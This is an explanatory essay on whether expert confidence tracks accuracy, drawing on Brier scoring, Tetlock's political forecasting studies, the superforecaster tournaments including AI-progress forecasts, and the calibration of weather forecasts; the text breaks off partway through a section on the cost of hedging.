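# Expert confidence, expert consensus and the critics: when confidence tracks accuracy and when agreement deserves trust

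## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

Expert confidence is how certain specialists are of their own judgments. Expert consensus is agreement on a claim among nearly all the active specialists in a field. Weather forecasters, statisticians and psychologists study confidence by comparing the probabilities people state with what then happens. Philosophers and historians of science study consensus, often by asking why some scientific agreements lasted and others did not. Most people cannot check a diagnosis or a climate model themselves, so they rely on how sure the experts sound and how many of them agree.

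Are experts who are more confident more often right or, as some people claim, less often? And when should an outsider side with a scientific consensus against the critics who reject it? Political forecasters, weather forecasters, doctors and scientists judging their own fields have all left records of stated confidence that researchers could score, and these help answer the first question. The second is harder to test, because a field settles a large dispute once and nobody has a hundred similar disputes to average over. The evidence comes from particular disputes over dark matter (unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity), continental drift, global warming and Covid-19.

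### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often things happen. Events she gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, and the same goes for events she gives a 60% or 30% chance. Calibration can only be judged over a long record of forecasts. If it rains on a day when she gave a 10% chance of rain, that proves very little about her calibration.

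Resolution is a separate skill from calibration. A forecaster has it if the events she calls likely happen more often than those she calls unlikely. Meteorologists often call calibration "reliability", and Merkle and Hartman (2018) call resolution "discrimination" in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

The Brier score combines both into one number. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

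Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to adjust their forecasts to get better scores. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give them no reason to do so. Squaring the forecast's error produces such a score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, it is 0.30, and if she says 50% to be cautious, it is 0.25. In general, a person who believes p and states q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

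Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the score of the version above. The large forecasting tournament that Merkle and Hartman analyse also uses the doubled scale, so a score of 0.30 on a yes-or-no question in that tournament equals 0.15 on the scale used here.

### Two forecasters and ten questions

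Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the chance of rain at ten weddings, and it rains at six. Ana says 60% for every wedding. Ben says 90% for five of them and 50% for the other five. It rains at all five weddings where Ben said 90% and at one of the five where he said 50%.

| Forecast | Number of weddings | Weddings with rain | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 |
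| Ben, 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Ben, 50% | 5 | 1 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 |

Ana's calibration is perfect because she said 60% and it rained 60% of the time. Ben was too low on the weddings he put at 90% and much too high on the ones he put at 50%. The usual measure of miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened. It is 0 for Ana and 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.05 for Ben. Yet Ben's Brier score is much better, at 0.13 against Ana's 0.24.

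An organiser with only five tents who followed Ben would send all five to weddings where it rained. Ana's forecasts would give him no reason to prefer one wedding to another, and if he picked at random, on average three would go to weddings where it rained.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts that make the difference visible:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

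Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share of events that happened in each group of forecasts and the overall share. In Ben's two groups, 100% and 20% of the events happened, each 40 points from the overall 60%, so his resolution is 0.16 and his score is 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.16 = 0.13. Ana has only one group, so her resolution is zero and her score is 0.24.

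*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats the uncertainty term as the benchmark for usefulness. A forecaster has to score below it, which means having more resolution than miscalibration, and Ana only equals it. Every record of constant hedging has the same weakness. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative. In a small example with real forecasts from Brier's paper, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

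Ben's fault is also the easier one to repair. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. A listener who knew from a long record that Ben's "90%" means nearly always and his "50%" means about one time in five could translate his forecasts, and on these ten weddings the translated forecasts would score 0.08. No translation would make Ana's 60% more informative. Ten questions are far too few to justify translating Ben's forecasts, though, because even if his 50% had been exactly right, it would have rained at one or none of his five 50% weddings nearly one time in five.

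Calibration matters a good deal to a listener who can't check the speaker's track record. A patient who hears "90% safe" from a surgeon she will meet only once has to take the number at face value.

### Three claims about overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Rating oneself against other people is separate from calibration, since a scientist can wrongly think she is the best in her field and still state sound probabilities.

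In the most common kind of test, people choose one of two answers and say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus their share of correct answers. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, give the example of a person who is 80% confident on average but gets 70% of the answers right, and so is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

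People who distrust experts often treat three different claims as one: that experts are overconfident on average, that their confidence has nothing to do with their accuracy, and that the surer they are, the more often they are wrong. People usually cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts for the third claim. Three imaginary experts illustrate the differences. Each answers 300 questions, 100 at each of three levels of confidence.

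| Stated confidence | Rosa: share right | Frank: share right | Ivan: share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 100% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| **Average confidence minus share right** | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| **Brier score** | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

All three average 80% confidence and get 65% right, so a researcher who measured only overconfidence could not tell them apart. Rosa's confidence rises with her accuracy, so a listener should treat every figure she gives as too high but still prefer the answers she is sure of. Frank's confidence is no guide to which of his answers are right. Ivan is right more often when he is less sure, so a listener should prefer the answers he doubts. Murphy's resolution term cannot distinguish Rosa from Ivan, because it measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels but not the direction of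 the difference. To see the direction, one has to look at the share of correct answers at each level.

Rosa's overconfidence worsens her score. Someone who said 65% for every answer would have scored 0.23, slightly better than she did. If her listeners lowered her figures to 50%, 65% and 80%, the adjusted figures would score 0.21.

Whether confidence rises with accuracy also depends on what one compares. The table compares different answers from the same person, but people who ask whether confident experts are more often right usually mean to compare different people, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose one expert is right 60% of the time when 70% confident and 80% of the time when 90% confident, while a bolder colleague is right 50% of the time when 80% confident and 70% of the time when 100% confident. Each is more accurate when more confident, but if both use their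 two confidence levels equally often, the bolder colleague is less accurate overall.

The choice of questions also matters. Winman and colleagues describe an argument, which they trace to Gerd Gigerenzer and others, that some of the overconfidence reported in the psychological literature arises because researchers picked unusually tricky questions. A rule that works well in ordinary life fails on a quiz made up of exceptions to it. So a measured overconfidence of 15 points depends on the questions as well as the person, and it matters who chose the questions.

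### How to score an error range

Many expert judgments are quantities, such as a distance, a date or a temperature. For these, the expert gives a range and says how likely it is to contain the true value. In Moore and Healy's example, the respondent gives a low and a high figure for the length of the Nile and is 90% sure that the right answer lies between them.

Such ranges can be scored by counting how often they contain the truth. Of twenty 90% ranges, about eighteen should contain it, and of twenty 75% ranges, about fifteen. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow and the person who gave them was overconfident in the sense Moore and Healy call overprecision. A small shortfall is weak evidence of this, because a perfectly calibrated person giving twenty 90% ranges on unrelated questions will catch the truth sixteen times or fewer about 13% of the time. Catching it only ten times is strong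 evidence, because a calibrated person would do that badly less than once in a hundred thousand attempts.

Counting hits has the same weakness as calibration by itself. A respondent who says that the Nile is between one kilometre and a million kilometres long will be right, but the answer is uninformative. The respondent could even be right exactly 90% of the time by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one. A fair assessment should therefore measure both how often the ranges contain the true value and how wide they are.

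### Experts, consensus and critics

A domain expert is a person with recognised training and work in the field that a question belongs to. The definition doesn't include accuracy, so we can test whether domain experts predict better than other people. It also applies only within the person's field. A cardiologist is a domain expert on heart attacks but a well-educated layperson on the spread of epidemics.

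A consensus exists when nearly all the active specialists accept a claim. It doesn't require unanimity because, as the philosopher Boaz Miller observes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, any large scientific community will probably contain some dissenters. For example, there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, though a few scientists deny it. Deciding whom to count is harder. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, prefer to ask scientists across broad fields such as physics or biology. They worry that people have used the label "true expert" to shut out important voices, and that a very small group can become an echo chamber. But a scientist in a distant part of the same broad field may never have read the evidence. For a technical claim, it seems better to start with the narrower group and use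 the wider group as a check.

Hawks reports in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal *Science*, thinks the public mistakes a scientific consensus for the result of an opinion poll. An opponent can then cast doubt on the consensus just by finding a few scientists who disagree. The weight of the agreement depends on the evidence that led the specialists to it and on whether the pieces of that evidence are independent of one another.

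An agency's official position doesn't by itself show how many specialists agree with it. A health ministry issues one position however divided specialists are. It often has to advise the public before the evidence is in, and it has aims besides accuracy, such as keeping the advice simple. Some official bodies do set out to report the consensus, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. But Miller also passes on a warning from the philosopher John Beatty that experts may hide their disagreements to protect their reputations or the public's trust in science. The economist David Friedman goes further in *Official Scientific Truth*, arguing that scientific truth comes out of a decentralised process, which sometimes ends with almost everyone in a field agreeing, and that no committee can establish it by proclamation. He seems right about how agreement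 forms, though a good committee report may still be the quickest way for an outsider to learn what the agreement is. A reasonable check is whether specialists with no tie to the agency would say the same.

A heterodox critic is a person, inside or outside the field, who rejects a claim that the field's specialists accept. The term does not imply that the critic is right or wrong. It does not cover a specialist who takes a side on an open question, or someone who accepts the science but objects to a policy. Galileo is the usual example of a critic who was right, but Miller contrasts him with the hundreds of misguided contrarians whom history has forgotten. Anyone who judges critics by the famous ones therefore overlooks most of the failures.

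## Political experts: are the most confident the least accurate?

The belief that the most confident experts are the least accurate owes much to *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's 2005 New Yorker review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*. Menand wrote that an expert's accuracy has "an inverse relationship to his or her self-confidence, renown" and, past a certain point, depth of knowledge. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* quotes the passage at length. Tetlock told the radio show Knowledge at Wharton that Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, had used the book's findings to question the experts on the other side.

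In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock described an inverse relationship between good judgment and the qualities that the media prize in pundits, above all tenacity in ideological combat. This is different from saying that the most confident experts are the least accurate, because a person can defend a theory tenaciously and still give cautious odds on next year's election. The book's evidence is stronger on tenacity than on confidence.

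### How Tetlock kept score

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he lists government officials, professors and journalists among them, whose views ranged from Marxist to libertarian. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and an average of twelve years' work in their fields.

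Each question had three possible outcomes. A question about economic growth, for example, might offer growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a 70% chance. Most questions concerned outcomes one, three or five years ahead. The experts answered questions both inside and outside their specialities, which let Tetlock compare specialists with what he called dilettantes, well-informed professionals forecasting in someone else's field.

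Tetlock puts the number of these forecasts at 28,000, while *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, gives 82,361 probability estimates. The larger figure probably counts three ratings per question, since 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and for what he called discrimination, which is close to resolution. He then compared the experts with several mechanical forecasters. The most famous is the "chimp", which gives every outcome a one-in-three chance.

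### Experts against chance and simple rules

The average expert only just beat the chimp. The Overcoming Bias post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces the book's results on a composite score, where higher is better. Its table includes two groups of experts whom Tetlock separated by thinking style: hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many small ones.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
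|---|---|
| Each outcome as common as in the recent past (broad version) | −0.045 |
| Each outcome as common as in the recent past (narrow version) | −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chimp: equal odds on every outcome | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Recent trend in the same case continues (bold version) | 0.025 |
| Recent trend in the same case continues (cautious version) | 0.035 |
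| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.070 |

The experts scored 0.01 better than the chimp and 0.07 worse than the best statistical models. Those models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain 20%. The simple rules that beat the experts assumed that whatever was happening in a particular case would continue. Rules that assumed each outcome would be as common as it had been in the recent past did worse than the chimp.

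The experts went wrong mostly by expecting too much change. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that forecasters overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo, and that specialists did this more than dilettantes. A specialist on a country can think of many ways its government might fall, and each one makes a fall seem more likely, even though in most years the government survives.

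Tetlock's book gives no reason to think that a person who rarely follows the news forecasts as well as a political scientist, although Menand wrote that professional forecasters "are no better than the rest of us". The people who matched the specialists were also professionals. Tetlock tested one group that was closer to the general public, undergraduates at Berkeley, and Collins calls their performance "truly woeful" beside that of the experts.

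### What specialist knowledge added

Knowing more about a region made experts more confident without making them noticeably more accurate on average. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives the book's figures for overconfidence: an average of 12 percentage points, over 20 for experts making long-term forecasts in their own field, and about 3 for people making short-term forecasts outside theirs. Those two groups differ in time span as well as expertise, so the whole gap can't be attributed to specialist knowledge.

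Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, argue that knowledge added so little accuracy because its returns diminish early in politics and economics. In their account, knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and a doctorate or professorship adds almost nothing to predictive accuracy. There may be little to learn about politics beyond that level that helps predict events three years ahead.

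The flat average also hides two opposite effects. According to Overcoming Bias, foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. Menand's remark that accuracy falls with depth of knowledge therefore fits hedgehogs but not foxes.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin took the two names from an ancient Greek line about a fox who knows many things and a hedgehog who knows one big thing. Tetlock tried many ways to tell good forecasters from bad ones before he settled on this difference in style of thinking, which was linked with accuracy at the 1% significance level. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left or right politics did not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

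Hedgehogs and foxes are the two ends of a scale, and many experts fall between them. Gardner and Tetlock describe hedgehogs as people who applied one analytical tool to every subject, said "moreover" more often than "however", and were far more likely to call an event certain or impossible. Foxes drew on varied sources and were happy to say "maybe". The outcomes hedgehogs expected included socialist, free-market and environmental ones, so their trouble did not come from one wrong ideology.

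Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock measured this against Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for how far new evidence should shift a belief. When events contradicted their forecasts, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the amount the theorem required and hedgehogs by 19%. When events confirmed their forecasts, foxes shifted by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%.

For example, suppose an expert is 60% sure that hard-liners control a government. She puts the chance of a crackdown within a year at 80% if they do and 30% if they don't. If no crackdown comes, her belief that hard-liners are in control should fall to 30% by Bayes' theorem. A typical fox would lower it to about 42%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 54%. If the crackdown does come, the belief should rise to 80%, and the fox would raise it to 72% and the hedgehog to 76%.

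The expert's own figures imply a 60% chance of a crackdown. A perfect Bayesian's confidence in the theory would rise 20 points if the crackdown happened and fall 30 points if it didn't, for an average change of zero. The fox's average change would also be close to zero. The hedgehog would gain 16 points after a crackdown and lose about 6 otherwise, for an average gain of about 7. An expert who updated like the hedgehog for twenty years would grow very confident whether or not her theory was any good.

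The experts explained their failures by saying that they had only got the timing wrong, that the event had nearly happened, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of safety. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores for these defences. He also tried giving extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%, because hedgehogs made more of them and might have deserved a reward for boldness. LeCompte reports that only implausibly generous credit for near misses closed the gap.

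The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' mistakes were large but went in different directions, so they cancelled out in the average. A newspaper reader who follows one hedgehog doesn't get this benefit.

Foxes had their own weakness, too much imagination. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question into many detailed scenarios, such as the ways Quebec might leave Canada or stay. The probabilities of scenarios that cover every possibility should add up to 1, but the experts' added up to 1.58 on average and the foxes' to 2.09. Even after adjusting their figures to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

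### Does confidence itself point the wrong way?

Tetlock's data contradict one version of the claim that confidence goes with error, in which an expert's surer forecasts come true less often than her doubtful ones. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports that 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not. Exactly one of three outcomes came true on each question, so an outcome picked at random had a one-in-three chance. The "sure things" happened more than twice as often as that, and the "impossible" events less than half as often, so these figures do not prove that experts know nothing, although people quote them as proof.

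An outcome an expert called certain was thus nearly five times as likely to happen as one she called impossible. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events the experts rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The experts resembled Rosa in the earlier example, whose confidence was always too high but still rose with her accuracy. A listener who moved the experts' figures towards the middle would have learned something useful from them.

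One possible exception is LeCompte's observation that hedgehogs tended to be wrong more often than right when they were boldest. This comes from the chapter on changing one's mind, where "boldest" may refer to predictions that rival theories made unlikely, so it need not conflict with the overall record of "sure things". Still, it's a good reason to be careful with a one-theory expert who predicts something startling.

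The claim could also mean that more confident people are less accurate than less confident people, which has some support. Hedgehogs gave forecasts of 0% or 100% more often than foxes and scored worse. But hedgehogs also differ from foxes in relying on a single theory, expecting more change and resisting evidence against their views. The comparison doesn't separate confidence from these habits, so it can't show that someone who is confident for other reasons, such as having good evidence, would do badly.

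The evidence on fame is similar but weaker. Tetlock found that experts prominent in the media tended to be less accurate than their less famous colleagues, and LeCompte reports that overconfidence rose with media prominence. Overcoming Bias calls the link between fame and accuracy mild and lists fame among the personal characteristics that did not reach statistical significance.

The probable cause is how journalists choose their guests. Tetlock asks his interviewer to imagine a television producer with two experts on Saudi Arabia. One predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other sees instability balanced by strong forces for order and expects little change. The producer will book the first, although the second has the better forecast in most years. So viewers who judge political experts by the ones on television see an unfavourable sample, even if fame does no harm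 to anybody's judgment.

### Hard questions and second thoughts

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's test made the chimp's random guesses look too good. Every question was hard, and its three answers were all plausible, so guessing at random never produced an absurd forecast, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Caplan argued that the experts would have done far better than chance on a mixture of hard and easy questions. Collins accepts this but thinks the more serious comparison still stands, because the trend-following rules faced the same hard questions and did better than the experts. In partial defence of the experts, he adds that they were filling in a survey, probably off the top of their heads, with nothing at stake.

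Caplan's point seems right about the headline that experts barely beat a chimp, since that result depends on the questions as much as on the experts. But it doesn't seem to defend experts in general. They also did worse than assuming that the trend continues, which is harder to explain away because anyone can follow that rule.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts in Tetlock's book had done. They say the book found that specialists struggled to outdo people from other fields, and had trouble beating forecasts based on how often events involving leaders, policies and the economy usually happen. It did not find that the experts' forecasts were no better than a chimp's. The complaint is fair, although Gardner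 and Tetlock had themselves called the average expert only a bit better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. They warned in the same essay against using the result to justify "populist know-nothingism".

The 2023 paper also scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. One explanation is that building a bomb takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can interpret, such as reactors and enrichment plants, whereas a secession can result from a sudden crisis. The samples were small and the paper lists several flaws in its design, so these results are only weak evidence about where expertise helps.

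### The Good Judgment tournaments

The stronger reply to pessimism about forecasting came from a four-year tournament among five research teams, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency that serves US intelligence, began in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%, and most concerned events between a month and a year away. Examples include whether there would be a fatal incident in the South China Sea and whether a member state would leave the European Union by a given date.

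Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA had hoped teams would beat the plain average of a crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. In a 2015 class (Edge, 2015), Tetlock reported that his team passed the fourth-year target in the first year. After two years IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. The volunteers were well educated, and most spent several hours a week on the task, but the project had not chosen them for expertise. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Confidence matched accuracy at nearly every level, not only on average. Both rose together as a question's closing date approached.

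One hour of training in probability reduced overconfidence, and working in an online team improved accuracy. Volunteers who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for those who had both training and a team.

More confidence went with less accuracy in only one place. The forecasts that expressed complete certainty, about 8% of the total, came true 84% of the time, while forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time. The worst of the certain forecasts came early in a question's life, when there was still a lot of time for something to go wrong. "Definitely" from a good amateur forecaster therefore probably means a little less than "very likely". The volunteers' ratings of their own expertise were also nearly useless for predicting who would be right.

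Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points and these volunteers by 2. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups answered different questions over different periods, and the volunteers' questions closed sooner. The volunteers also saw their scores regularly, which Moore and colleagues suspect mattered a good deal. They warn that the result does not vindicate expert judgment, since the people they studied were not experts trying to sell books.

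The project put its best performers from the first year, about the top 2%, together in elite teams. Tetlock called these people superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, they should have slipped back towards the average in later years. Tetlock reports that they stayed ahead from year to year and across different kinds of question, so some people appear to have a real and general skill at forecasting. He also writes that the project's estimates were "reportedly" 30% better than those of intelligence officers with access to classified information, but that figure is second-hand.

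Superforecasters beat ordinary volunteers, but *Expert Political Judgment* can't show whether they also beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review, points out that nobody had yet identified any skilled amateurs when Tetlock collected his data.

### Superforecasters against domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute compared 80 domain experts with 89 superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It asked them 172 questions about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

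Overall, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a small gap that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

The two groups' results were less even on the AI questions. Both thought it unlikely that AI would advance as far as it did, and superforecasters thought it less likely than domain experts did. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

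| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Superforecasters have the best known forecasting records, yet they were more certain than the experts that these four events would not happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone would be weak evidence against them. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not four times as strong, because all four depended on how fast large language models would improve, and a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong.

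On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, and the domain experts more so than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes captured in 2024 and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

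Domain experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Tetlock had found the same tendency in political specialists, who overpredicted change more than dilettantes did. So the AI results aren't clear proof that the experts understood their subject better. They may expect rapid change in whatever they work on, and AI did change rapidly. But the superforecasters' trust in the status quo is no safer as a general rule, since it fails when something unusual is happening.

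Again, neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals by about one standard deviation, but it had only a weak lead over the no-change rule and none over the trend rule.

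The tournament's main purpose was to compare views on catastrophes that might happen by 2100. Short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to those views, so the 38 scored questions are little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to believe.

Forecasts over a shorter period seem to have gone better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with AI benchmark results for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The survey's respondents forecast only about a year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead.

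In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys several hundred AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

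About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who hears only one expert will therefore miss much of the uncertainty in the field, even if that expert is honest about her own.

In the spring of 2026 the panel estimated again, as it had in its first survey, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, ranks technologies by impact, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who took both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters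 fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts.

The foxes in Tetlock's study stood out for their readiness to change their minds, and the AI results of 2025 gave superforecasters more reason to change theirs. Even so, 74% of the panel's participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all desk work for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected that agreement by 2050. Nobody can score these forecasts for many years, so the convergence between the two groups shows what they now believe but not who was right.

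## Weather forecasters and doctors: when confidence is earned

Tetlock's political experts forecast events years ahead, on questions that rarely come up twice. Weather forecasters answer nearly the same question every day and know by the next day whether it rained, so if any experts are entitled to sound sure, they should be.

If a specialist is right nine times out of ten when she feels sure, her confidence is useful information, and a listener who hears only "it's possible" misses it. The case for confident experts depends on such specialists existing, and weather records are the best place to look for them.

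### Rain forecasts

The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, explain that a 30% forecast means a 30% chance of at least a hundredth of an inch of rain at any given point in the forecast area. The service checks its forecasts against one official rain gauge in the area.

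In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 weather predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. Of those he had called almost certain, 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he had called doubtful (cited in Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, *Calibration of Probabilities*, 1976).

Later American forecasters gave less accurate probabilities. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951 overstated the chance of rain over most of the probability scale, as did Murphy and Winkler's forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle, who made 7,188 forecasts. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect that the Salt Lake City forecasters were hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet without one.

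The best early evidence comes from the Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service), which scored forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. The stated chance of rain differed from the share of wet periods by an average of only 3 percentage points for the period immediately ahead and 5 points for the third period ahead. The forecasters also gave fewer high probabilities for later periods, which were harder to forecast. Murphy told Lichtenstein and colleagues that the forecasters did well because they had years of practice with probabilities and because these were real working forecasts rather than an experiment. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that weather forecasters can produce reliable probabilities for temperature as well as rain.

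Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million rain forecasts made for 734 American weather stations between 2008 and 2010. The table gives some of their averages for October to March.

| Forecaster and days ahead | Average stated chance of rain | Share of periods with rain |
|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service, 1 day | 20.1% | 21.8% |
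| National Weather Service, 3 days | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| The Weather Channel, 1 day | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| The Weather Channel, 7 days | 16.6% | 21.7% |
| The Weather Channel, 8 days | 23.9% | 21.6% |

The National Weather Service's figures were slightly too low. This may be partly because its website showed no number for a 0% chance and usually none for 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted blanks as zero. The Weather Channel's average jumped by 7 points between the seventh and eighth day, probably because of a change in its methods rather than in the atmosphere.

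These averages are a weaker test than the Weather Bureau's, which compared forecasts with outcomes at each level of probability. Someone who forecast 22% every day would match the averages almost perfectly.

### What hedging costs

Suppose a forecaster has good grounds for a 95% chance of rain but says 70% because she doesn't want to sound arrogant, while a colleague has grounds for 70% but says 95%. By the formula given earlier for the Brier score, each misstatement worsens the forecaster's expected score by the same amount, 0.0625. Understating a well-founded belief is therefore as much a calibration error as overstating a weak one.

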